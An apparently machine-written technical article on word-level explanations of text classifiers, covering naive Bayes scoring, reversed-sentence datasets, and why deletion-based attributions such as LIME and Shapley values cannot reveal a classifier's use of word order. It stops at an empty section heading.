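# Word-level explanations of text classifiers when only word order decides the label

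## What does it mean to explain a text classifier word by word?

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories. It might label an email as spam or not spam, a film review as positive or negative, or a research paper by subject. A word-level explanation gives each word a number for its share in the decision, usually shown as colored highlighting. These explanations are easy to understand and work for many texts. They work poorly when the category depends on word order, most clearly when two categories use exactly the same words in different orders.

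People who build language software routinely use these explanations, but not all are satisfied with them. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers from nine countries. All 15 had used SHAP or LIME on tasks such as hate-speech detection and matching résumés to jobs. These two popular methods score words by altering a text and recording how the output changes. Eleven of those interviewed found their methods insufficient for their needs. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how common that dissatisfaction is, but they show that word scores are used in working systems as well as in research papers.

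### From a text to a bag of words

Most text classifiers learn from documents that people have labeled. A training procedure uses these examples to fit a function that maps a new document to one of the classes. Many classifiers return more than a label. A probabilistic classifier, for example, also gives each class a probability (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*). An explanation usually divides that probability, or the raw score behind it, among the words.

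The function takes numbers as input. The simplest way to get them from a text is the bag of words, which records how often each word occurs but not where. Here are two short texts represented this way.

| Text | bites | dog | man |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog bites man | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| man bites dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rows are identical, so a classifier that receives only these counts must give both sentences the same label and the same probability, however much data it was trained on.

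How much word order matters depends on the task. Troxler and Schelldorfer (2023), in *Actuarial Applications of Natural Language Processing Using Transformers*, consider an insurer with written accident reports. Word counts may well be enough to separate car accidents from fire claims, but they are not enough to predict which of two drivers was at fault, since both drivers appear in the report whoever hit whom. Richer representations such as word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together, also lose the order if the program averages them, because the average is the same in any sequence. Networks that process words one after another, or together with their positions, can keep the order.

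### Scoring a text with naive Bayes

Naive Bayes is the classic bag-of-words classifier, and its arithmetic already contains a word-by-word explanation. It picks the class y that is most probable given the words. Bayes' rule turns that probability around:

P(y | words) = P(y) × P(words | y) / P(words)

The denominator is the same for every class, so it can go. The term P(words | y) is harder to deal with, because it would need a separate estimate for every possible combination of words. Naive Bayes replaces it with a product of one estimate per word:

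P(y | words) ∝ P(y) × P(word₁ | y) × … × P(wordₙ | y)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose a newspaper sorts its stories into front page and inside pages, and the estimates for "dog bites man" are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Front page | Inside pages | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(y) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | −1.386 |
| dog | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | +0.693 |
| bites | 0.01 | 0.002 | 5 | +1.609 |
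| man | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 | 0 |
| Product (sum, for logs) | 0.0000012 | 0.00000048 | 2.5 | +0.916 |

The front page wins by 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 71%.

The last column is useful because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so naive Bayes in log form is a linear function of its inputs, as Jurafsky and Martin point out. The front-page score starts at −1.386, then "bites" adds 1.609, "dog" adds 0.693 and "man" adds nothing. These figures account for the whole prediction. They are the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", though according to an old newsroom saying only the second is news.

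### Three assumptions that travel together

Naive Bayes ignores order, treats words as independent once the class is known, and adds up their effects. These three properties are easy to mix up, and doing so causes a lot of confusion about word scores.

A sum of word scores can capture word order if each word's score may depend on its position. In a made-up set of three-word headlines, the middle word is always "bites". In class A, the first word is "dog" 90% of the time and "man" 10%, while the last word is "man" 90% of the time and "dog" 10%. Class B has these percentages reversed, and the two classes are equally common. Within each class, the first and last words are independent, so their log scores still add. "Dog" in first place adds ln 9, about 2.197, toward class A, and so does "man" in last place. The odds are therefore 81 to 1 for class A when the headline is "dog bites man", and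 81 to 1 for class B when it is "man bites dog". The only assumption that fails here is that position is irrelevant.

The usual way to recover lost word order is to count bigrams, which are pairs of neighboring words. "Dog bites man" then yields "dog bites" and "bites man", while "man bites dog" yields "man bites" and "bites dog", so the two texts no longer have the same counts. Bigrams capture order only within a span of two words, and there can be very many of them, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million pairs. They also don't make the independence assumption of naive Bayes true. The pair after "dog bites" has to begin with "bites", but naive Bayes multiplies the probabilities of the two pairs as though the second could begin with any word.

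The independence assumption can also fail when word order doesn't matter. *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers* (Rennie et al., 2003) describes a classifier that separates documents about Boston from documents about San Francisco. "San" and "Francisco" rarely occur apart, so each mention of San Francisco adds two points, while each mention of Boston adds one. A document that mentions Boston five times and San Francisco three times is therefore assigned to San Francisco, six points to five. Giving "San" and "Francisco" half a point each would fix the error, and the classifier would still add up word scores. A model can therefore add up word effects without assuming that the words are independent. Logistic regression has the same additive form as naive Bayes, but it fits all its weights jointly, so correlated words do not count double (O'Connor, 2020, *Logistic Regression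 Classifiers*).

Additivity fails when "not" reverses the sentiment of another word. If "good" and "not bad" are positive, and "bad" and "not good" are negative, a single fixed score for "not" would have to be negative to reverse "good" and positive to reverse "bad", which is impossible. This problem doesn't depend on word order, because the four bags of words are all different, and a classifier could label each one correctly from the bag alone if it treated "not" and the other word jointly. Jurafsky and Martin describe a simple workaround, which attaches a prefix to every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark. "Didn't like this movie" then contains the artificial word "NOT_like", and the scores can be added again because a single feature with its own score represents the interaction.

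Words that are independent given the class always produce log scores that add, so in the "not good" example, where additivity fails, independence must fail too. The San Francisco example shows that log scores can also add when words are not independent. Additivity can fail while independence holds if effects are measured in probability instead of logs. In the newspaper classifier, a story with no words yet has a 20% chance of the front page. "Dog" alone raises that by 13.3 percentage points and "bites" alone by 35.6, a total of 48.9, but the two together raise it by 51.4. The model is the same and its words are still independent given the class, so whether effects add up depends partly on which output one chooses to explain.

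### One number per word, for one prediction

A word-level attribution is meant to provide something like the log column in the newspaper table for any classifier. For a text of n words, it returns n numbers, each an estimate of how much one word mattered to the prediction. (Many models work with tokens, which can be pieces of words, and the attribution then returns one number per token.) *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls this the most common form of explanation by highlighting.

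With naive Bayes the numbers fall out of the model. A large neural network has no such column to read off, so an attribution method has to construct one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the template that the best-known methods share:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is the word's score, and φ₀ is the model's output for a reference input, such as a text with every word blanked out. When all the words are present, the total should equal the model's output. The methods use nearly the same formula and differ mainly in how they find the scores. The explanation is therefore additive even if the model is not. Because z records only whether each word is present, it cannot represent moving a word to another position.

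The template works well when the effects in the model add. For a linear model, LIME's score for a word is about what a reader would want to know. It is roughly the word's weight in the model times its TF-IDF value, as Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) showed in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. TF-IDF is a word count scaled down for words that are common throughout the collection.

When the effects of inputs don't add, the method still has to assign their joint effect to individual inputs. Sarpong and Commey use a function that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, so neither has any effect without the other. If the comparison starts from zero for both, two standard methods give each input a score of one half. If it starts with the first input already at 1, one of those methods gives the second input all the credit. Both results are calculated correctly, but a reader who sees two halves cannot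 tell whether the inputs matter only together or contribute half a point each. Sun gives an example from fact-checking in which the name "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both the claim and the evidence. Separate scores for the two occurrences cannot show that the match matters.

An attribution also concerns only one prediction. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) calls this a local explanation, as opposed to a global one, which describes a model's overall behavior. A list of a class's typical words is neither, since one can compile it from the labeled texts without a model. In the newspaper example, "bites" is five times as common in front-page stories, whether or not the story being classified contains the word. The distinction is less clear for naive Bayes, which gives a word the same score in every text. But in a model that uses context, "good" can count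 toward a negative label when "not" precedes it, even if "good" tops the list of words typical of positive reviews.

The main families of attribution method get their numbers in different ways:

- Deletion methods remove, mask or replace a word and record how far the output moves.
- Surrogate methods, of which LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the best known, delete many random sets of words and fit a simple model to the resulting outputs.
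- Shapley methods, such as SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), average the effect of adding a word to every possible subset of the other words.
- Gradient methods take the derivative of the output with respect to the numbers that encode each word, which amounts, as *Interpreto* (2025) puts it, to the limit of infinitely small perturbations.
- Relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network layer by layer while keeping the total constant, something that *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) describes as hard to guarantee in transformers, the networks behind current language models.
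- Attention methods use the weights with which a transformer mixes information from different words.

### Faithful, or only plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasons.

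Word highlights are especially open to this. Most people would accept a highlight on "bites" in a front-page story, whatever the classifier did. Testing whether users do better with the explanation doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though no highlight had anything to do with the model's reasoning. Human approval is also a poor test, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model.

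For heat maps over text, they identify a further condition in the literature, which they call the linearity assumption and do not endorse. Under this assumption, some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the others. "Independently" here refers to effects on the model, so the condition is close to additivity. It is different from the naive Bayes assumption, which is about how words occur together in a class.

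Six years later, Sun still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and the indirect tests can disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg had expected that a strict yes-or-no standard would eventually fail every method, because an explanation loses information by simplifying and will depart from what the model did on some inputs. They propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. They allow that the same method might pass on the sentiment of film reviews and fail on question answering.

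## How is a dataset built in which only word order decides the label?

The faithfulness of a word-level explanation can depend on the task, so testing how it handles word order requires a task in which only order decides the label. Ordinary texts rarely provide one, because the words and their order usually indicate the same label. One way to separate the two is to train a classifier to tell a set of sentences from copies with the word order reversed, which gives both classes exactly the same words.

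### Building the dataset

Three real sentences are enough to show the procedure. "Germany is the powerhouse of the EU" and "Why were the Viking raids so successful?" are examples from Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy's *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024). "What are you doing out there?" comes from a collection of books that Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) used in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. There are four steps:

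1. Split each sentence into words, change all letters to lower case and delete the punctuation.
2. Delete duplicates and any sentence that is the same in both directions.
3. Assign each remaining sentence to the training set or the test set.
4. Label the sentence "original", write its words in the opposite order, label the result "reversed", and put it in the same set.

| Pair | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
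| 1 | germany is the powerhouse of the eu | original |
| 1 | eu the of powerhouse the is germany | reversed |
| 2 | why were the viking raids so successful | original |
| 2 | successful so raids viking the were why | reversed |
| 3 | what are you doing out there | original |
| 3 | there out doing you are what | reversed |

### Why the bag of words is no help

Let x = (w₁, …, wₙ) be a sentence and r(x) = (wₙ, …, w₁) its reversal. Reversal moves the word at position i to position n + 1 − i without adding or removing any words. Each word therefore occurs as often in r(x) as in x, so the two texts have the same bag of words.

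Now take any bag B and count the texts that have it. For every original among them, its reversal is there too, so the two labels are equally common:

P(original | B) = P(reversed | B) = 1/2

This remains true if two originals share a bag, as "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" do, because each brings its own reversal.

No single word therefore carries any information about the label. In the table above, "the" accounts for 3 of the 20 words in each class. The ratio of the two frequencies is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a naive Bayes classifier would give "the" a score of zero, as it would every other word. Combinations of words don't help either. In the earlier example with "not good" and "not bad", a classifier could find the right label by considering two words jointly, but here both labels are equally likely even given the complete list of words.

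A bag-of-words classifier cannot tell the two texts in a pair apart, so it gives both the same label and gets exactly one right. Its accuracy on complete pairs is therefore exactly 50%, however it was trained. This assumes that the classifier is deterministic and always chooses one of the two labels. If it chose a label at random for each text, it would score 50% only on average.

The result also applies to some large neural networks. BERT and RoBERTa are transformers that process all the words of a text at once. They learn word order only from position embeddings, which are numbers added to each word to encode its place. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) write that without these embeddings, such models resemble very large bags of words. They tested this by training a simple classifier to tell, from a network's internal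 representations, which of two words came first in a sentence. It was right 80–82% of the time with an ordinary RoBERTa and 50–53% with a version without position embeddings. GPT-2 is different because each word can draw only on the words before it, which provides some information about order even without position embeddings.

### Leaks, and how to close them

The proof is about lists of words, but real classifiers receive characters or tokens. Careless formatting can make the two bags differ, so the proof no longer applies. It can also leave the bags equal but mark every reversed text in one obvious place, so a classifier can predict the label from that place alone.

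Punctuation is the most visible problem. *Order Matters* (2015), which trained language models on text in different orders, reverses "This is a sentence." to ". sentence a is This". That did no harm there because each model saw only one order, but in a classification dataset the full stop at the front would identify every reversed text. Moving it back to the end helps only if the program treats it as a separate item. A program that splits text at spaces would produce "sentence." from the original but "sentence" and "This." from the reversal. The safe remedy is to separate the punctuation first, then either delete it or keep the final mark at the end. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021), a study of how models respond to scrambled text, keeps the final mark at the end.

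The capital letter causes a similar problem. If "This" keeps its capital, the reversal ends with a capitalized word. If the builder capitalizes the new first word instead, the original contains "This" and "sentence" while the reversal contains "this" and "Sentence", so the bags of words differ for any model that distinguishes capitals. Putting both versions in lower case solves this. Gupta and colleagues print an example with "Specific" in the original and "specific" in the reversal. If RoBERTa, which distinguishes capitals, received the texts in that form, it could have recognized some reversals by the missing capital alone.

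Differences in subword tokens are harder to notice. GPT-2's tokenizer counts the space before a word as part of the token, so "germany" at the start of a text and "germany" after another word are different tokens. Starting every text with a space removes the difference. Reversing tokens instead of words also scrambles any word that spans several tokens, and a classifier could identify the reversed text by these broken words. When Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) reversed tokens in *Mission*, "bookshelf", which GPT-2 divides into "books", "he" and "lf", became "lf", "he", "books". Reversing whole words before tokenizing avoids this problem, and any pair whose token counts still differ should be discarded.

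A length limit can also invalidate the proof, because many classifiers cut off texts after a fixed number of tokens. A long original then loses its last words, while its reversal loses the original's first words. Texts therefore have to be shortened before they are reversed.

A sentence whose words read the same in both directions, such as "never say never", would appear twice with opposite labels. The proof still holds, but no classifier, even one that uses word order, can label both copies correctly. If 2% of the pairs are palindromes, no classifier can exceed 99% accuracy. The same conflict arises if the collection contains both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The builder should delete both palindromes and such reversed pairs.

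Training a bag-of-words classifier is a useful final check. On complete pairs, any accuracy other than exactly 50% means that the bags differ in at least one pair. The check cannot detect a full stop at the front of a sentence, because the bags are still equal, so the builder also has to look at the first and last tokens.

### Why pairs must stay together

Suppose a program assigns each text at random to the training set with probability 80% and otherwise to the test set, without keeping pairs together. For about 80% of the test texts, the other member of the pair is in the training set with the opposite label. A model that has memorized the label for each bag gets all of these wrong. For the remaining 20%, both members are in the test set, so their bag is absent from the training set and the model gets half of them right. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%.

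A score that far below chance suggests that the model has learned something about the labels. Swapping its two answers would give a score of 90%, still without using word order. Less extreme memorizing lowers the score less, but it still pulls it below 50% and can hide a model's real knowledge of word order. Assigning sentences to the two sets before reversing them prevents this.

Another solution is to use each sentence in only one version. Conneau and colleagues did this in a task where the classifier had to recognize whether the two halves of a sentence had been swapped. No model can then memorize the other version, but the classes no longer contain exactly the same words. A classifier that ignores word order is therefore expected to score 50%, but no longer guaranteed to, as it would be with complete pairs. A classifier using averaged word embeddings scored 54.8%. They describe this as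 random performance, but on 10,000 test sentences chance would rarely move the score by more than one point, so something other than word order probably provided a little information about the label.

### Reversal is an easy task

A classifier that can use order has a simple best strategy. Let P(x) be the probability of finding text x among natural sentences. In the reversed class, x appears exactly as often as r(x) appears among the originals. With equally large classes, Bayes' rule gives:

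P(original | x) = P(x) / (P(x) + P(r(x)))

The classifier only has to compare how likely the text is forward and backward. "Eu the of powerhouse the is germany" is far less likely than the original, and seeing this takes no knowledge of Germany. For "Sam beats John", an example from Chen and colleagues, the reversal is an equally good sentence, so the formula gives one half and even a perfect classifier can only guess. Such cases are rare among longer English sentences. Gupta and colleagues asked crowd workers whether texts were comprehensible, and the workers rejected 95.6% of the reversed sentences but only 7.8% of the originals.

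Nearly every part of a long sentence shows whether it has been reversed. A sentence of n words contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of words, adjacent or not, and reversal changes the order of every pair. The sentence about Germany has 21 pairs, six of them adjacent. "Of the" is common in English and "the of" is very rare, so this pair alone is nearly enough to identify the sentence's direction. "Is the" and "the powerhouse" are further evidence of the same direction.

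Much of this evidence is redundant. Suppose each of the six neighboring pairs favors the correct direction by odds of 4 to 1, and treat the pairs as independent, which exaggerates their combined strength. The combined odds are 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1, a probability of 99.98%. Deleting one word leaves six words and five neighboring pairs. If these are equally informative, the odds are 1,024 to 1 and the probability is 99.90%. The prediction depends entirely on word order, but removing any one word changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which matters for explanation methods that score words by deleting them.

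Results from Gupta and colleagues fit this account. They changed texts in nine ways, including reversing, sorting and shuffling them, and trained a separate model to recognize each kind of change. They then tested every model on all nine. Every model detected reversed texts more often than sorted or shuffled ones. The gap was small for models trained on these reorderings but large for some others. A model trained to recognize replaced words detected 87% of the reversed texts, 50% of the sorted ones and 49% of the shuffled ones.

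### What other constructions isolate

There are many other ways to reorder a text without changing its words. They differ in how much evidence they leave and what a classifier has to detect. The table applies five of them to "the cat chased the mouse", where A and B are invented marker words.

| Construction | Result | What the classifier must notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | mouse the chased cat the | the direction of the sentence |
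| Random shuffle | the the chased mouse cat | that the order is abnormal |
| Swap of two neighbors | the chased cat the mouse | one local disturbance |
| Swap of subject and object | the mouse chased the cat | who did what to whom |
| Two markers | the A cat chased B the mouse, or the B cat chased A the mouse | which marker comes first |

Reversed text is as regular as normal text, while shuffled text has lost most of its regularity. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, proved that the perplexity of a sequence, a measure of how hard it is to predict, does not depend on the order in which its parts are predicted, provided the probabilities are consistent. For two words, this means that P(w₁)P(w₂ | w₁) equals P(w₂)P(w₁ | w₂). The GPT-2 models they trained forward and backward on scientific text largely but not completely agreed. In *Order Matters*,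 models for normal and for reversed text both reached a perplexity of 86. Kallini and colleagues found that GPT-2 learned reversed English almost as well as its English control, and randomly shuffled English much less well. These comparisons use a separate model for each direction. A single model of normal English would assign a reversed sentence a very low probability, and a classifier can use that difference.

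In principle, a classifier must learn which direction text runs to recognize reversals, but it can recognize shuffled texts from their disorder alone. In practice, it may learn something less specific. The model that Gupta and colleagues trained on reversed texts also flagged 99.0% of sorted texts and 98.6% of shuffled ones. It seems to have learned to recognize normal text and reject everything else, although missing capitals could have contributed to these results.

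Random shuffles also preserve some of the original order, leaving half of all word pairs in the same relative order on average. In a sentence of n different words, a given neighboring pair has a 1/n chance of staying adjacent and in order, which is 20% for five words and 5% for twenty. Short sentences therefore add noise, and Ravishankar and colleagues found many such pairs in shuffled text. Gupta and colleagues avoided them by reshuffling until none remained. Shuffling chunks of two or three words instead preserves order within the chunks and tests sensitivity to order over longer distances. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) makes finer distinctions in five languages. One of its variants shuffles only the content words and leaves words such as "the" and "of" in place, and another swaps each word with one that depends on it grammatically.

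Swapping two neighboring words removes most of the redundancy, because only one pair changes order. Conneau and colleagues published such a dataset, called bigram shift, with 100,000 training sentences. Naive Bayes scored 49.5% with single words and 63.8% with bigrams, while human judges reached 98%. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) notes that the swaps leave out sentence beginnings and punctuation. This removes two of the leaks described above. In *Topic Aware Probing* (2024), standard word embeddings did no better on this task than random ones, as one would expect if word meanings were irrelevant.

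Swapping subject and object produces two normal sentences, so a classifier can't succeed by rejecting strange text. But the label then has to depend on who does what, because it would often be impossible to tell which sentence was the original. Chen and colleagues trained a model to restore the order of scrambled sentences. It succeeded 94.8% of the time with sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only Sam can throw, but 50.6% of the time with sentences like "Sam beats John".

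Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, solved the labeling problem by using two sentences. If the first is "The woman is more cheerful than the man", the second either repeats it, which counts as entailment, or swaps "the woman" and "the man", which counts as contradiction. A bag-of-words model scored exactly 50.0%, as the proof requires. In a variant that changed "more" to "less", it scored 30.2%. The model could also answer "neutral", which was never correct, and a score of 30.2% implies that it did so about 40% of the time.

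In the marker construction, the label depends only on the order of two words. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted two invented tokens into film reviews and online comments, at random places up to 50 tokens apart, and let their order determine the label. They also inserted one of the tokens alone into some unmodified texts without changing the label, so that its presence would not reveal the label. Unlike with reversal, removing either marker removes the evidence, and the builder knows in advance which two tokens matter. This makes the construction useful for testing explanations, but a rule about two artificial words is further from natural language.

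No standard published dataset appears to pair sentences with their word-by-word reversals. The nearest is probably the dataset in *Recognizing Arrow Of Time In The Short Stories* (2019), which has 294,265 training examples from Project Gutenberg, a library of free electronic books. Each example is two paragraphs in their true or reversed order. The words within each paragraph stay in sequence, so the task concerns how a story progresses rather than word order.

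### Can models learn these labels?

Classifiers must be able to learn an order-only label for there to be successful predictions to explain, and several experiments show that they can. The model that Gupta and colleagues trained on reversed texts recognized 99.86% of new reversed texts. When they trained RoBERTa on all nine kinds of altered text at once, with "invalid" as an extra class, it identified 95% to 99.8% of the altered texts, depending on the dataset. Its accuracy on normal texts fell by less than two percentage points.

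*Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION* (Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo, 2023) applied the same idea to shuffled text. For every normal example, Forced Invalidation adds one labeled "invalid", made by shuffling the text in chunks of one, two or three words. In tests of question answering, inference and grammar, the trained models flagged 92% to 100% of shuffled texts and at most about 3% of normal ones. Detection was usually lower for longer chunks, which leave more pairs of neighboring words intact. On MNLI, a large inference dataset, with the first sentence of each pair shuffled, the model flagged 99.2% of texts shuffled word by word and 94.5% of those shuffled in three-word chunks.

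Models can also learn the less redundant constructions. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa to distinguish real sentences from copies with two random words swapped, and it reached about 95% on new sentences. Bastings and colleagues trained models on planted rules, including the marker rule. These models scored at least 99.7% on test texts containing the rules, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (Lu and Datta, 2022) reports at least 98% on artificial rules such as whether a sequence begins with a repeated symbol.

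Whether a model classifies the exchanged comparisons correctly depends on its training data. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a sentence encoder on ordinary inference examples, and it scored 50.4% on these comparisons, barely better than the bag of words. After further training on 40,000 comparisons, it scored 99.8% on new ones, but its accuracy on the ordinary examples fell from 84.8% to 56.4%. A new model trained on both sets together scored 85.0% on the ordinary examples and more than 99% on the comparisons.

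These classifiers are small and old by the standards of 2026. More recent research examines how well models can learn a language with altered word order, rather than whether they can recognize the alteration. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) finds that irregular word order makes a language harder for models to learn, but reversing its sentences makes little difference.

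## What do word scores show when only order matters?

A classifier that recognizes reversed sentences makes correct predictions that depend entirely on word order. Such predictions are usually explained by deleting words, singly or in groups, and recording how the output changes. The remaining words stay in the same order, so deletion never reverses them, which is the one change that would flip the label. A classifier that relies on word order can therefore get the same word scores as one that ignores it.

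### Two classifiers with the same explanation

Two classifiers, both simple enough to check by hand, judge whether a sentence is the original, "dogs chase cats", or its reversal, "cats chase dogs". Each outputs +1 for "original", −1 for "reversed" and 0 for undecided.

- Classifier A outputs +1 if at least two of the three words are present and stand in the original order, −1 if they stand in the reversed order, and 0 otherwise.
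- Classifier B outputs +1 if at least two of the three words are present in any order, and 0 otherwise.

| Text | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| no words, or any one word | 0 | 0 |
| dogs chase / dogs cats / chase cats | +1 | +1 |
| dogs chase cats | +1 | +1 |
| chase dogs / cats dogs / cats chase | −1 | +1 |
| cats chase dogs | −1 | +1 |

A labels both full sentences correctly. B labels both as original, so it is right half the time, like every classifier that ignores order. But A and B agree on "dogs chase cats" and on every version of it with words deleted.

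The simplest deletion method is leave-one-out. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) defines its score for word i as f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ), where x₋ᵢ is the text without that word. Deleting "dogs" leaves "chase cats", for which both classifiers still output +1, so "dogs" scores 1 − 1 = 0. "Chase" and "cats" also score 0.

For a Shapley value, the average over all subsets S of the other words is weighted:

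φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here n is the number of words, |S| is the size of the subset, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the weight from adding the words one at a time and averaging over every possible sequence of additions. Each word goes into its original place in the sentence, whenever it is added. In the example, a word raises the output from 0 to 1 only if it is the second to be added. That happens in two of the six possible sequences, so each word gets 1/3.

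The simplest surrogate is an ordinary linear regression on all eight subsets, weighted equally. The output averages 3/4 over the four texts that contain "dogs" and 1/4 over the four that don't. The slope for "dogs" is the difference, 1/2, and the other two words get the same slope. The fit has an R² of 0.75, so it accounts for three quarters of the variation in the outputs.

| Classifier and text | Output | Leave-one-out, each word | Shapley, each word | Linear fit, each word |
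|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, dogs chase cats | +1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| B, dogs chase cats | +1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A, cats chase dogs | −1 | 0 | −1/3 | −1/2 |
| B, cats chase dogs | +1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first two rows are identical, although A always predicts the right label and B does no better than chance. When the sentence is reversed, A's Shapley values and slopes change sign, although the words are the same. A reader who compared A's two explanations could conclude that A uses word order. But these methods explain one prediction at a time, and either explanation alone would also fit a classifier that had learned to associate these three words with one of the labels.

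### Why deletion methods cannot tell them apart

The example doesn't depend on the details of the three calculations. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, can each be described by three choices: how to remove parts of the input, which output to observe, and how to summarize the results. The first two choices produce a table with one number for each subset of the words, and the third turns this table into scores. If two classifiers produce the same table, any way of summarizing it gives both classifiers the same scores.

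Every classifier that uses word order has such a double. Take any classifier A and any sentence x without repeated words. Now define a classifier B that sorts the words of its input into the order they have in x, and then applies A. B ignores order, because every arrangement of the same words ends up in the same sequence. It also agrees with A on x and on every shortened version of x, since sorting leaves those texts unchanged. Deletion methods therefore give A and B the same explanation of x. (The classifier B in the example is what this recipe produces from A.)

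The shortened versions are also a small fraction of the texts a model could receive. The six different words in "What are you doing out there" can form 1,957 texts in any order, without repeating a word. Deleting words from the original produces only 64 of these.

Two trained networks will rarely agree exactly on every shortened text, but if they nearly agree, their word scores will be close. A leave-one-out score is a difference between two outputs, and a Shapley value is an average of such differences. If the two models' outputs never differ by more than 0.01 on the shortened texts, their scores can't differ by more than 0.02, even if the models give opposite answers to the reversed sentence.

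The argument applies whether the method deletes a word or replaces it with a fixed mask, because the other words stay in the same order either way. It is weaker when a word occurs twice. In "the dogs chase the cats", deleting either "the" leaves the same bag of words but in a different order, so comparing the model's outputs on the two resulting texts gives some information about how it uses order.

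Another exception is a version of the Shapley value that handles missing words by averaging over real texts. In Sarpong and Commey's notation, v(S) is then E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the expected output given the known parts of the input. Suppose the data consist of the two full sentences, equally common. If only the first word, "dogs", is known, the text must be "dogs chase cats" and A's expected output is +1. If only the second word, "chase", is known, the expected output is 0. A's scores are then 1/2 for "dogs", 0 for "chase" and 1/2 for "cats", whereas B's are all 0 because it outputs +1 for both sentences. This version separates the classifiers because it conditions on places as well as words. However, Covert and colleagues describe it as computationally challenging, and it still attaches the score to the word "dogs" rather than to its place at the front. More commonly, as Lu and Datta point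 out, Shapley methods for text treat a sentence like a row in a table and give no score to word order.

### How LIME scores a text

LIME's scores for the example depend on details that the plain linear fit leaves out. Mardaoui and Garreau describe the default procedure for text exactly. For a text with d different words, LIME:

1. draws a number s from 1 to d, each equally likely;
2. picks s of the words at random and deletes every occurrence of them;
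3. runs the classifier on the shortened text;
4. repeats this until it has 5,000 shortened texts;
5. gives each one a weight that falls as more words are missing;
6. fits a linear formula to the outputs by weighted ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.

The coefficients are the word scores. The weight depends only on the share of words deleted:

weight = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) )

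The bandwidth ν is 0.25 by default. For a three-word sentence, the weight is then 0.76 with one word missing, 0.24 with two and 0.0003 with all three.

For "dogs chase cats", nearly all the weight falls on the texts with two words left, where the output is 1, and those with one word left, where it is 0. A straight line fits both groups almost perfectly, with R² above 0.99, and each word's slope is close to 1 instead of 1/2. The formula then predicts about 2 for the full sentence, twice the true output. A and B again get the same scores and the same R², so a model can depend on word order even when the fit is close.

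Mardaoui and Garreau's proofs mostly support LIME. For example, they show that if a classifier outputs 1 when a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything", LIME gives these three words large scores and all the others scores near zero. But their analysis assumes that the classifier receives only TF-IDF values, a weighted bag of words that ignores order. On shortened versions of "dogs chase cats", classifier A's output also depends only on which words are present, and it outputs 1 if any two of the three remain. LIME describes that rule reasonably well, but the rule holds only while the words stay in their original order.

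Drawing more samples wouldn't help distinguish A from B. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's scores settle around fixed values as the number of shortened texts grows, and these values are the same for A and B. Bandwidth can affect the scores much more than the number of samples does. In one of their experiments, the score for "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

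Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* They chose to represent text as a bag of words because it is easy to understand, but warned that some representations are too weak to explain some model behavior. Their example is a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro. LIME explains images by graying out patches, but the sepia tone isn't in any one patch. Word order is similar, since no single word contains it.

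### What the bag-of-words switch changes

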